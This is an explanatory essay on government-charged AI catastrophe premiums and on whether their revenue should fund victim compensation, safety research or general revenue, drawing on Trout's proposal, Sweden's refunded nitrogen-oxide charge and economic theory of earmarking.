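# Earmarking the revenue from AI catastrophe premiums: compensation, safety research or general revenue

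## What is an AI catastrophe premium, and why would it leave money to spend?

An AI catastrophe premium is a fee that a government would charge frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In return, the government would indemnify them, which means it would promise to pay the damages a developer would otherwise owe if its system caused a catastrophe. The fee would be higher for developers whose work is riskier.

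A government would collect premiums every year, but a catastrophe may not happen for decades, or at all, and one that did could cost far more than all the premiums collected by then. The government would therefore usually be holding money with no victims to pay. It could save the money for future victims, spend it on making AI safer, or treat it like any other tax receipt. The United States has already faced versions of this choice with vaccine injuries and toxic waste.

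### Why the threat of damages falls short

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. That reason weakens once the harm exceeds what the company can pay, because other people bear the rest of the loss. A company that lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full therefore takes too little care. The standard term for such a company, which Cristian Trout (2025) uses in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is "judgment-proof".

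Suppose, for illustration, that a developer runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss. The harm then averages $500 million a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the funds that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had on hand at $131 billion. A company with that much money and nothing else to lose could pay at most $131 billion, so the same risk costs it only $131 million a year on average. If a precaution could remove the risk entirely for $200 million a year, society would gain $300 million a year on average. But the company would be $69 million a year worse off, so it will decline the precaution if it cares only about money.

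The calculation above could overstate or understate a real company's reasons for caution. Victims might have to compete with other creditors for the $131 billion, since Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Victims also couldn't reach the shareholders' other wealth, because limited liability caps a shareholder's loss at the sum invested. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, argues that the state grants this privilege on the premise that insurance, regulation or some other arrangement takes care of the harm. On the other hand, the shareholders could lose the company itself, which gives them a reason for caution that the calculation leaves out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gave the company's expected value as more than $1 trillion.

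Trout now puts less weight on judgment-proofness than he once did. In 2025 he asked whether developers could survive a $20 billion liability, and concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, while many start-ups might not. He thought other pressures, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, mattered at least as much. His figures for the start-ups are now badly out of date (he valued Anthropic at about $60 billion), but a $500 billion loss is 25 times the one he tested. So the problem has probably shrunk for ordinary disasters and remains for the very largest.

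### What private insurers will cover

The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. Drivers must carry it partly because many could not pay for a serious crash, and an insurer that charges riskier customers more gives them a reason to reduce their risk. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommended the same for frontier developers, up to the largest loss that insurers can bear, which appears to be small.

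Anthropic filed the public version of its S-1, the registration document for its share offering, on 26 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company told investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also described the market for AI cover as "nascent and evolving", as quoted in the National Law Review, and said that it might be unable to buy some kinds of cover. This is weak evidence by itself, because companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News.

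The policy limits are better evidence. The large reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the reporter that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in describing a gap because he sells AI insurance, but the record outside AI supports him. Trout found that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, pay in the low billions, and that no company seems to hold more than about $20 billion of cover in total. That would cover 4 per cent of a $500 billion loss, while the Munich Re policy would cover 0.01 per cent.

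AI losses are hard to insure because of their size and because many could occur at once. An insurer stays solvent by holding many risks that rarely strike together, but thousands of businesses now rely on the same few AI models. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They cannot price a fault in one widely used model that sets off thousands of claims at once. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the US policy institute RAND, identifies five mechanisms by which AI losses could accumulate across different lines of insurance.

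In response, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file, and AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its own. The exclusions matter less for catastrophes, because ordinary policies already leave out war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. New AI cover is arriving for small and medium-sized businesses. The insurer Cowbell will sell them a standalone AI liability policy from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

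Some industry officials have therefore asked the US government to backstop the liability. Governments have done this for terrorism and nuclear power, but it is difficult to do without removing the developer's last reason to be careful.

### Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program

The most detailed answer comes from *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), a workshop paper. Trout observes that government already carries this risk for free, because no government can credibly promise to leave disaster victims or a vital industry without help. He proposes that government charge a premium for carrying it.

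Any developer that trains a model above a threshold of "effective compute" would have to participate. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are, so that a developer with better algorithms could not stay below the threshold by using fewer chips. A government agency would estimate the factor. The developer would owe a fee for each training run above the threshold, and the fee would rise with effective compute.

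Setting the fee takes two further numbers for each kind of disaster: how much damage it would do, and how likely it is. A government agency, for which Trout suggests the Department of Homeland Security, would estimate the damage. Trout writes down no formula, but a fee that prices risk in this way comes to

fee = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

where each L is the agency's damage figure for one disaster and each p is the chance that a model trained at that scale causes it.

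The probabilities are hard to estimate because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate them from, and the people who know most about a new model work for the company that would pay the fee. Trout proposes surveying experts regularly, perhaps yearly, including the developers' own staff. They would typically estimate how likely a given disaster is, within a given period, from a model trained with a given amount of compute. Their answers would set the scale of fees until the next survey. A developer that had skipped the latest survey would not be allowed to train a new frontier model.

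To get honest answers, Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 30 per cent of respondents choose "1 in 100" and the typical prediction was 10 per cent, those who chose it score well. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so a respondent's sincere answer is the one most likely to beat the group's prediction. A respondent who expects most others to be honest can therefore expect to earn the most by being honest too.

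Developers have a reason to give dishonestly low estimates, since a low estimate means a low fee. Trout suggests that the government could either pay enough for honest answers to outweigh the saving, or ignore a developer's answers when it calculates that developer's own fee. He would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and have independent experts make up the great majority of respondents.

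This could well draw out honest opinions, but it wouldn't test whether they are right, because the scoring compares respondents only with each other. If the field were sincerely mistaken about the risk, the fee would be wrong too. Trout asks for more empirical tests. He also leaves it unclear how a developer's own precautions would affect its fee. The fee is based on effective compute, and two companies could use the same amount but take very different levels of care. He does mention an individual fee for each developer, which would presumably need survey questions about particular companies.

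In return for the fee, the government would take over the liability. Trout compares this with the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear indemnity law, which based fees on a plant's maximum power output, so the fees gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely. Trout accepts that the indemnity would be worthless in a catastrophe that ended humanity, since nobody would be left to claim it or to pay. In that case, he writes, the fee is in effect a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity can be expected to impose on others, which makes the payer take that harm into account.

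No government appears to have charged an AI catastrophe premium by December 2026, though most of the public discussion concerns the United States and a scheme elsewhere could have attracted less notice. In Washington, liability for frontier AI was unresolved in the autumn, and Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* rated the competing bills as unlikely to advance soon. The proposals described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* concern the power to halt dangerous models and do not mention a premium. In November, officials on a White House task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure, as Eastland reported in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026). Developers would then get some relief from liability in return for information rather than a fee.

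Trout has since put more of his effort into private insurance. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), he, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani proposed a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Kvist co-founded, so both have a commercial stake in private insurance. Trout has not dropped the idea of public premiums. In 2025 he still held that government could charge risk-based premiums for disasters too large for any private insurer.

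### An invented example

The following example will serve for the rest of the discussion. Its numbers are invented for easy arithmetic and are nobody's estimate of the real risk. Five frontier developers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of causing a $500 billion loss. The premium for each is a thousandth of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion a year, and the government collects $2.5 billion a year in all. (Trout's fee falls due with each training run. A yearly charge is simpler and changes nothing important.)

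A developer of Anthropic's size could pay this without much trouble. Anthropic reported revenue of about $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. At that pace, the premium would be roughly 1.5 per cent of its annual revenue.

Over a very long time, the scheme balances. At $2.5 billion a year, the government collects $500 billion in two centuries, during which it should expect about one catastrophe. But it will probably go decades without paying a claim. If the five risks are independent, the chance that a given year passes without a catastrophe is 0.999 to the fifth power, or about 99.5 per cent. The chance of ten such years in a row is about 95 per cent, and by the end of them the government has collected $25 billion. The chance of thirty in a row is about 86 per cent, and by then it has collected $75 billion. A car insurer with a million customers pays out premiums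 almost as fast as it collects them, because some customers crash every week. Under this scheme, the money accumulates for years until, in one rare year, the government faces a bill 200 times the annual premium revenue.

Different assumptions would change the amounts, but most years would still be quiet. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100 for each developer, revenue would be $25 billion a year, and about 95 per cent of years would be quiet. If the five developers' models shared a flaw and tended to fail together, the average loss would stay the same, but it would fall in fewer and worse years.

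### Where the money could go

The $2.5 billion could go into a compensation fund, which would save it for future victims. It could instead fund safety research, as Trout recommends. It could also go into general revenue, which is government income that the legislature may spend on anything. Most US income tax goes into general revenue.

Setting the premiums aside for victims or research would require earmarking, which means that a law reserves the revenue from a particular tax or charge for a particular purpose. In the US federal budget, earmarked money often goes into a trust fund, which is an account in the government's books. The Treasury credits the revenue to the account, usually spends the cash on current government expenses, and gives the fund Treasury securities in exchange. Those securities record what the government owes the fund, and the Treasury redeems them when the fund has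 bills to pay.

Spending the money credited to an account requires an appropriation, the legal authority to spend public money, which only the legislature can grant. Congress can give a fund standing authority, so that payments go out whenever someone qualifies for them, or it can require a new vote each year. So even if a law reserved all $2.5 billion for safety research, researchers might still have to wait for Congress to release it.

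In Trout's scheme, the government promises to pay the indemnity, and he does not limit it to the balance of any account. If one of the five developers caused its $500 billion loss in the tenth year, the government would owe the full amount whether it had saved the first $25 billion, spent it on research or used it to pay for roads. It would have to tax or borrow to cover whatever it had not saved.

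## Does the premium make developers safer whatever the money is spent on?

A developer that pays a premium can lower its bill by lowering its risk. This gives it a reason to be careful whether the government saves the money, spends it on research or builds roads with it. The main exception is when a developer gets money back based on what it paid. Trout intends his fee to bring about the socially optimal level of care. He also recommends a use for the revenue, but the fee could achieve that level of care even if the revenue were spent differently.

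### Why the use of the money drops out

Let x be the amount a developer spends on care each year, which could include testing, security and the cost of slower releases. Let p(x) be its yearly chance of causing the loss, which falls as x rises, and let L be the size of the loss. The premium is p(x)L. The government has taken over the liability, so the developer's yearly cost is

x + p(x)L

A developer that wants to keep this total low will spend more on care as long as an extra dollar takes more than a dollar off the premium. It stops where

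−p′(x)L = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in the chance of a loss from one more dollar of care. It is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side equal the saving on the premium. Since p(x)L is also the average yearly harm to other people, the level of care that minimizes the developer's costs also minimizes society's.

In the invented example, suppose that each developer gets its yearly risk of a $500 billion loss down to 1 in 1,000 by spending $500 million a year on care, and that the risk halves whenever the spending doubles. A developer's options would then include these:

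| Yearly spending on care | Yearly chance of the loss | Premium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 1 in 500 | $1,000 million | $1,250 million |
| $400 million | 1 in 800 | $625 million | $1,025 million |
| $500 million | 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | $1,000 million |
| $625 million | 1 in 1,250 | $400 million | $1,025 million |
| $1,000 million | 1 in 2,000 | $250 million | $1,250 million |

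With the premium, the developer does best by spending $500 million. Under ordinary liability, if it had only $131 billion to lose, the figure Mowshowitz gave for Anthropic's funds, it would do best by spending about $256 million, and its risk would be about 1 in 512. On these numbers, the premium cuts the risk roughly in half.

If the government spends the revenue on a better electricity grid that is worth $100 million a year to the developer, every total in the last column falls by $100 million, and $500 million is still the cheapest level of care. It is also the cheapest if the spending doesn't benefit the developer. A large enough benefit might keep a company in business that the premium would have driven out, but it gives no company a reason to be less careful.

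Economists know this result best from pollution charges. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, showed that a company facing a plain charge cuts its emissions until removing one more unit would cost as much as the charge. They also remarked that economists had traditionally given little attention to the revenue from environmental taxes.

### When developers get their money back

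Suppose instead that the government returns a share s of each developer's own payment. The developer's cost becomes x + (1 − s)p(x)L, and it stops where

−(1 − s)p′(x)L = 1

If the government returns part of the premium to the developer, lowering the premium by a dollar saves the developer less than a dollar, so it takes less care. If the government returned three-quarters, a developer that spent $500 million on precautions would pay $625 million in all, including the unreturned quarter of its $500 million premium. If it spent only $250 million, its premium would double to $1 billion, but it would pay only $500 million in all. The developer would choose the lower spending and run a 1-in-500 risk, slightly higher than under ordinary liability. If the government returned the whole premium, the developer would have no financial reason to take care.

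A legislature probably wouldn't refund premiums directly, but it could do much the same by giving a tax credit for premiums or by awarding research grants in proportion to past payments. An ordinary tax deduction is harmless if the developer can also deduct its spending on care, because both costs then fall by the same proportion.

A refund reduces a developer's spending on care only if it grows with the developer's payment. If the government sent each developer a fixed $400 million a year, each would still spend $500 million on care. If it instead divided each year's revenue equally among the five developers, each would get back a fifth of its own payment. Each would then cut its spending on care to about $447 million, and the risk would rise to about 1 in 894.

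### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Since 1992, Sweden has returned nearly all the revenue from its charge on nitrogen oxides to the plants that pay it, while keeping most of the incentive to cut emissions. These gases come from combustion, acidify lakes and damage health. The charge began at 40 kronor (about $5) per kilogram and covered some 200 plants that each produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year. The government later extended it to smaller plants and raised it to 50 kronor.

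Each plant pays for what it emits. Naturvårdsverket, the Swedish environmental protection agency, deducts its costs and divides the rest among the plants according to how much energy they produced. Two plants with the same energy output therefore get the same refund, but the dirtier one pays more. According to Naturvårdsverket's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), the annual report on the charge, plants owed about 573 million kronor for 2024 and were refunded about 561 million. Of 415 production units, 113 got back more than they paid.

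Sterner and Höglund calculated how much of the incentive to cut emissions remains when the charge is refunded. If the charge is t per kilogram and a company produces a share s of all the energy in the scheme, it cuts emissions until removing another kilogram would cost t(1 − s). The company saves the full charge on each kilogram it avoids, but its refund falls by a share s of that charge. With 200 equal producers and a charge of 40 kronor per kilogram, each company would lose 0.2 kronor of refund for every 40 kronor it saved.

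The government chose a refund partly because measuring emissions at small plants was too expensive. An ordinary tax on large plants alone would have encouraged companies to run small ones, which may be dirtier.

Emissions per unit of energy fell by 40 per cent at the original plants between 1992 and 1998. Other things could have contributed, as the plants also had to meet legal limits. But Sterner and Höglund found that the plants that joined in 1996 and 1997 entered with emission rates similar to those of the original plants in 1992, and that their rates began to fall at once. This suggests that the charge helped cause the fall. The agency estimated that plants had cut about 18,600 tons, compared with 6,000 tons a year under legal limits alone. *Refunded emission payments and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues, 2015) found that the scheme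 had a significant effect on the adoption of equipment that cleans the gases after combustion.

The improvement has since stalled. Naturvårdsverket put the total fall in emissions per unit of energy at about 57 per cent since the charge began, but the 2024 rate was almost the same as in 2014. Naturvårdsverket's *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift*, a proposal to reform the charge, recommended returning only 60 per cent of the revenue, partly because the agency thought the refund weakened the incentive to cut emissions. It also described the refund as a subsidy to energy from combustion. The refund formula supports the second criticism more than the first, because with many plants the refund barely changes the reward for removing a kilogram but makes producing energy cheaper than it would be under a tax. This probably mattered little in Sweden, since Sterner and Höglund estimated that a tax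 at the same rate would have reduced output by only 2 to 3 per cent.

A similar refund would work less well for AI because there are few frontier developers. If five equal companies shared the revenue by output, each would get back a fifth of its own payment, and care would fall by as much as under equal division. A company with half the industry's output would spend about $354 million on care instead of $500 million, and its risk would rise to about 1 in 707. Sterner and Höglund warned of this problem in industries where a few companies hold large shares. They also noted that the refund requires a common measure of output. Swedish plants all produce energy, but the obvious measures for AI are revenue and computing power, and a refund based on either would reward developers for expanding.

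### Paying the victims

Paying the money to victims doesn't change the developer's incentive, but it might change the victims' behaviour. The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates argued in *The Theory of Environmental Policy* (1975) that, for harms such as smoke, government should charge the polluter without compensating the victims. Someone who lives beside a smoky factory can move away or fit filters, and will do so if that costs less than putting up with the smoke. If the government compensates the neighbour for all the damage, the neighbour has no reason to do either.

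Baumol and Oates made an exception for harms they called depletable, where one victim's share leaves less for the others. Rubbish is depletable because what is dumped in one garden can't also lie in another. Smoke isn't, because one person breathing it leaves as much for the neighbours. For depletable harms, they thought efficiency required compensation too. In *Depletable externalities and Pigouvian taxation*, Freeman argued that the distinction should instead depend on whether victims can control, at no cost, how much of the harmful substance they receive. A landowner who can refuse rubbish at no cost will refuse all of it unless somebody pays, even if that land is the best place to put it.

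Some victims of an AI catastrophe could have protected themselves. Suppose a backup system costing $1 million a year would reduce a hospital's losses in a catastrophe by $300 million. In the invented example, the chance of a catastrophe in any year is about 0.5 per cent. If every catastrophe hits the hospital, the backup saves $1.5 million a year on average, which is more than it costs. But if the government promised to cover half of the hospital's losses, the hospital itself would save only $750,000 a year and would be better off without the backup.

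The argument is much weaker for people who can do nothing to protect themselves. If an AI system helped someone release an engineered virus, most victims could not have known which precautions to take or which developer to avoid. People also have strong reasons to avoid death and serious injury even when the government would compensate them or their families. A government worried that compensation would make people less careful could pay for deaths and injuries in full and cover only part of business losses.

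This objection applies more to promising compensation than to saving premiums for it. In Trout's scheme, the government would owe the damages whether or not it saved the premiums, so saving them gives the hospital no extra reason to skip the backup unless the hospital expects a dedicated fund to pay faster or more generously.

### Spending that reduces the risk directly

Some uses of the revenue could make catastrophes less likely without changing what developers gain from taking care. Jiang (2001), in *Earmarking of pollution charges and the sub-optimality of the Pigouvian tax*, argued that the usual case for a Pigouvian charge leaves out this possibility. Jiang found that when a government can spend the revenue from a pollution charge on environmental protection, a pure Pigouvian tax is usually not the best policy.

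Suppose a public research programme costing $1 billion a year would halve every developer's risk at any given level of care. Each developer should then spend about $354 million on care, and its risk would fall to about 1 in 1,414. The total of care and expected harm would be about $707 million per developer instead of $1 billion. Across five developers, that saves almost $1.5 billion a year, which is more than the programme costs. The developers would be right to spend less on care, because the research already removes some of the risk.

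Spending the revenue on safety research works only if the programme reduces expected costs by more than it costs to run, and if developers wouldn't have paid for it themselves. They might not have paid if their rivals could use the results for free. The agency must also recalculate the premium once the research has lowered the risk. If it kept charging for the old risk, developers would go on spending $500 million each on care when $354 million was enough.

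Even then, the premium doesn't have to fund the programme. A programme that saves more than it costs is worth funding from income tax, and if the legislature would do that, the premium can equal the expected harm and its revenue can be spent elsewhere. The case for funding the programme from the premium is strongest when the legislature would not otherwise pay for it, or when other taxes are costly to raise. Even in those cases, the programme may not need all the revenue. In this example, the premiums would bring in about $1.8 billion a year after the research had reduced the risk, so reserving all of it for a $1 billion programme would set aside $800 million more than the programme could usefully spend.

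### When the premium misses a developer's precautions

These calculations assume that the premium falls by the right amount when a developer becomes more careful. Sweden's emissions charge can come close to this because plants measure the gas they emit. The agency's guidance, *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*, requires plants to have their instruments checked at least once a year against measurements by an accredited laboratory. But nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe that way.

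A premium that reflects only part of the benefit of care has the same effect as a refund. If each dollar of true reduction in expected harm lowers the premium by only r dollars, the developer stops spending on care where −r p′(x)L = 1. With r at one half, it would spend about $354 million on care and run a 1-in-707 risk, as it would if the government refunded half of its premium. If r were below about 0.26, replacing ordinary liability with the premium would lead a developer with $131 billion to lose to take less care.

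Trout's scheme could have this problem, since a fee based only on effective compute would not reward a developer for testing a model more thoroughly. But Trout expects developers to learn from the expert surveys which risks they must reduce to lower their fees. For that to work, the experts would need to know what each company was doing and judge how much it affected the risk.

Trout's own work on nuclear insurance gives some reason for doubt. He concluded that premiums and similar tools would not by themselves get insurers' customers to take the socially optimal level of care. He blamed the cost of monitoring customers, the difficulty of predicting rare losses from past ones, and the expense of modelling how accidents happen. He thought private insurers might still do better than public agencies, which have fewer resources and no profit motive to get the price right.

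## When do economists favour earmarking over general revenue?

Most economists favour general revenue. McCleary's review of World Bank experience, *The Earmarking of Government Revenue* (1991), says that earmarking had few supporters among economists and public administrators. The main exceptions are economists who doubt that legislators will spend general revenue well, or that a government will stick to a good policy after adopting it.

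### Putting each dollar where it does most good

A government gets the most from its money when the last dollar it spends on each programme does the same amount of good. If the last dollar for roads brings $1.50 of benefits and the last dollar for AI safety research brings $1.20, moving a dollar from research to roads adds 30 cents of benefits. An earmark that has any effect prevents the government from moving money in this way.

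Suppose the first $1 billion a year of safety research brings $3 of benefits per dollar, further research brings 50 cents per dollar, and roads bring $1.50. With $2.5 billion of premium revenue, a legislature free to choose would put $1 billion into research and the rest into roads, for total benefits of $5.25 billion. If a law reserved all $2.5 billion for research, the benefits would be $3.75 billion. If research instead brought $3 per dollar for the first $4 billion, a sensible legislature would spend all $4 billion on it with or without the earmark.

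The revenue would match the cost of a worthwhile programme only by coincidence. The premium depends on the expected harm, while the cost of research depends on how many good projects there are and what researchers charge. The government could change the premium to fit the programme, but this would give developers the wrong incentive. In the invented example, raising $5 billion a year instead of $2.5 billion would require a premium of four times the expected harm, because developers would respond by reducing their risk. Each would spend $1 billion a year on care when $500 million was enough. Care and expected harm would together cost $1.25 billion per developer instead of $1 billion, a waste of $1.25 billion a year across the five developers.

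Bös (1999), in *Earmarked Taxation*, describes a real case of such a mismatch. The "water penny", a German state tax, charged water users to compensate farmers who had lost out from environmental restrictions. When it became clear that the tax raised more than was needed to compensate the farmers, the government dropped the earmark.

Revenue and need can also move in opposite directions. In *New policies create a new politics*, Henry Ergas criticized 2008 Australian proposals to reserve the revenue from selling emissions permits for clean energy and related purposes. He argued that the more likely research is to succeed, the more government should spend on it, but the lower the current price of emissions should be. Tying the research budget to permit revenue would therefore distort the price, the budget or both. The AI premium could have the same problem. In the earlier example, a research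 programme that halved the risk at any given level of care reduced premium revenue from $2.5 billion to about $1.8 billion.

However, revenue and need would rise together if AI itself became more dangerous. If new capabilities quadrupled the chance of a catastrophe at any given level of care, developers would double their spending on care and premium revenue would double to $5 billion. The value of a programme that halved the risk would also double, from about $1.5 billion a year to $2.9 billion. A legislature could therefore learn something from premium revenue about how much safety research is worth, though not how much it costs. Researchers also might not be able to use a sudden doubling of their budget. Ergas warned that the supply of scientists grows slowly, so extra money for one field may mostly raise pay and draw people away from other fields.

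Ergas also cited several European governments that had reserved congestion charges and road tolls for public transport. One reason to subsidize buses and trains is that drivers pay too little for using crowded roads, so a proper road charge should lead to smaller subsidies. Earmarking led to larger subsidies, and many of the projects it funded had very low returns. He thought earmarking also encourages lobbying, because the groups that receive the money can concentrate on defending a single tax.

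Earmarking can also hide the cost of spending. A government that spends $2.5 billion of premiums on research gives up whatever else the money could have funded, including lower taxes. Yet Ergas quoted an Australian government review which claimed that permit revenue could pay for its chosen purposes "without placing pressure on public finances".

### Using the premium to cut other taxes

Most taxes cost the public more than they raise, because they discourage work or investment. Suppose people in a country earn $1,000 billion a year and pay 40 per cent of it in tax, and the government raises the rate to 41 per cent. If nobody changed their behaviour, the government would collect another $10 billion. But some people work less, and total earnings fall by about $5 billion. The government loses the tax on those earnings, so it gains only about $8 billion.

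Taxpayers are still about $10 billion worse off. Those who cut their hours lost some pay, but after tax it was worth little more to them than the free time they gained. Raising $8 billion has therefore cost taxpayers $10 billion, or $1.25 per dollar raised. Economists call this the marginal cost of public funds. The real figure depends on the tax and on how strongly people respond to it.

If each dollar of income tax cuts is worth $1.25 to taxpayers, using $2.5 billion of premiums to cut income tax would be worth about $3.1 billion to them. Safety research would be a better use of the money only if it brought more than $1.25 of benefits per dollar. In the example above, only the first $1 billion of research does so, by a wide margin.

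A premium equal to the expected harm has no such hidden cost, because it discourages only activity that does more harm than good. Ergas therefore argued that using the revenue from a pure Pigouvian charge to cut other taxes is a net gain. Supporters of environmental taxes call this a "double dividend" because the charge reduces harm and its revenue makes the rest of the tax system less costly. The strongest version of the claim is that the charge would be worth having even if it prevented no harm.

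The main objection is that the premium can discourage work too. If developers pass it on to their customers, AI services cost more, and so do goods that other companies make with them. An hour's pay then buys less, just as it would after a rise in income tax. If customers bear the full $2.5 billion, the premium may discourage about as much work as the tax cut encourages, and the second dividend disappears. The dividend could turn negative, because prices would also rise to cover what developers spend on care. The objection is weaker if shareholders bear the premium out of unusually high profits.

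This is a good reason not to adopt a premium merely to improve the tax system, but it matters much less for deciding where the revenue should go. Once the premium exists, it raises prices however the government uses the money, and each dollar used to cut income tax is still worth about $1.25. The more practical difficulty is that a legislature with extra general revenue doesn't have to cut taxes and could spend the money on something worth less than either the tax cut or the research.

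### Buchanan's two services

The usual case for general revenue assumes that a government decides on taxes and spending together and wants the best for everyone. James Buchanan's *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963) dropped that assumption. In his model, a budget authority divides general revenue between two services, and voters decide only the size of the total budget. Under earmarking, each service has its own tax, and voters decide on each tax separately.

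Buchanan's *Public Finance in Democratic Process*, finished in 1966, gives the example of a town that provides police and fire protection. One voter pays a fixed share of the cost of each service. If she could decide on each separately, she would choose to pay $16 for fire protection and $24 for police, or $40 in all.

Under general funding, the result depends on how the authority divides the money:

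| Split between fire and police | Total the voter prefers | Fire | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–70 | $35.16 | $10.55 | $24.61 |
| 40–60 | $40.00 | $16.00 | $24.00 |
| 50–50 | $44.87 | $22.44 | $22.44 |

A 40–60 split happens to match what she wants, so general funding gives the same result as separate taxes. With an even split, she can get the police she wants only by buying just as much fire protection. She values police highly and finds extra fire protection worth almost what it costs, so she supports a bigger budget. She gets about 40 per cent more fire protection than she would have chosen separately, and slightly less police. With a 30–70 split, she supports a smaller budget and gets about a third less fire protection.

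Both the 50–50 and 30–70 splits leave her worse off. Under separate taxes, she could have voted for $22.44 on each service but preferred $16 and $24. Buchanan noted, however, that separate decisions take more political effort, which counts in favour of a general budget, and he didn't conclude that earmarking is always better.

Buchanan's example fits the premium badly, because his voter pays for the services she receives. Five companies would pay the premium, while the public would receive most of the benefit from safety research. A voter who pays nothing has no reason to stop at research that brings $1.25 per dollar, and would prefer research worth 50 cents per dollar to none. Some of the cost would reach voters through the price of AI services, but few would know how much. Even well-informed voters couldn't use the premium to choose a research budget without setting the premium above or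 below the expected harm.

Buchanan's students also complained that citizens choose leaders, not taxes and budgets. He replied that his models remain relevant as long as voters' wishes constrain their representatives, but conceded that the models fail if citizens lose all influence. Few members of Congress are likely to win or lose a seat over the size of an AI safety fund. Developers and research groups would follow the decision much more closely than most voters.

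Another part of the argument, which McCleary drew from Buchanan and the economist Charles Goetz, fits better. Earmarking can break a deadlock between groups that don't trust each other. Suppose that 30 per cent of legislators support the premium regardless, 30 per cent support it only if it pays for safety research, and 40 per cent oppose it. The premium fails if the money goes to general revenue and passes if the law reserves it for research. In the earlier example, the premium roughly halved each developer's risk, which could outweigh some wasteful research spending. But this justifies an earmark only if the second group would really vote against the premium without one.

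### Paying for what you receive

Buchanan's approach belongs to an older tradition in economics, the benefit principle, which holds that people should pay taxes according to the benefits they receive. McCleary thought the case for earmarking was strongest where the payers clearly receive what the money buys, as when motorists' fuel taxes pay for roads. The case is much weaker for a liquor tax reserved for schools, because a government cannot infer how much education people want from how much they drink.

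A developer receives the indemnity in return for its premium, so the use of the revenue that best fits the benefit principle is a fund that pays the claims the indemnity covers. Safety research fits less closely because it would benefit everyone whom a catastrophe might have hurt, as well as developers if it lowered their premiums.

The principle is a good argument for charging developers, but it doesn't settle where the money should go. McCleary pointed out that a government can pay the proceeds of a benefit tax into its general pool. A driver who buys car insurance gets what she paid for if the insurer pays her claim, whichever account the money comes from. Likewise, a developer gets what it paid for as long as the government honours the indemnity. A separate fund would help only if it made the government more likely to pay, or to pay faster.

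According to Ergas, an earmarked tax improves public decisions only if it works as a payment for the benefit, taxpayers can see how the money is used, and the tax determines how much the government spends at the margin. The last condition often fails. For example, if Congress wanted to spend $4 billion on research and used income tax to supplement $2.5 billion in premiums, raising the premiums would just reduce the income tax contribution.

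### When the legislature doesn't know the cost

Bös disputed Buchanan's conclusion, which assumed that once a service has its own tax, the voter in the middle of the range of opinion makes each decision. Bös argued that somebody must still collect the tax and somebody else must spend it, and that both have interests of their own.

In his model, a parliament employs one minister to raise a tax and another to provide a public service. The spending minister enjoys running a larger service. He also knows more than parliament about what it costs, and parliament can't see how hard he works to keep the cost down. Parliament has to set the tax before it learns the cost, so a tax meant to pay for the whole service must raise enough for the most expensive case. Usually the service costs less and money is left over. A parliament that wants the greatest public benefit would use the surplus elsewhere,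 so it is less likely than a fully informed government to find a strict earmark worthwhile.

A parliament that wants votes is more inclined to earmark, but Bös found that it would then pay too much for the service. This happens when those who would gain from a surplus have no political weight, and general taxpayers have more weight than the spending ministry's supporters. Taxpayers want to keep the minister's pay low, which gives him less reason to work hard. The cost of the service then rises until it uses up the revenue. Bös therefore rejected the claim that earmarking pressures government to be efficient.

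Safety research fits this model fairly well, since nobody knows beforehand which projects will succeed or what they will cost. If a good programme might cost between $1 billion and $2.5 billion a year, reserving all the premiums would cover even the most expensive year. In a year when the programme cost only $1 billion, the agency would have $1.5 billion more than it needed and little reason to return it. The law could instead reserve a fixed $1 billion and send the rest to general revenue, but Congress would have to find more money whenever the programme cost more than that.

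### When an incumbent distrusts its successor

A government might accept this waste if it expected the next government to waste even more. Brett and Keen (2000) used this idea in *Political uncertainty and the earmarking of environmental taxes* to explain why governments so often earmark the revenue from environmental taxes instead of using it to cut other taxes.

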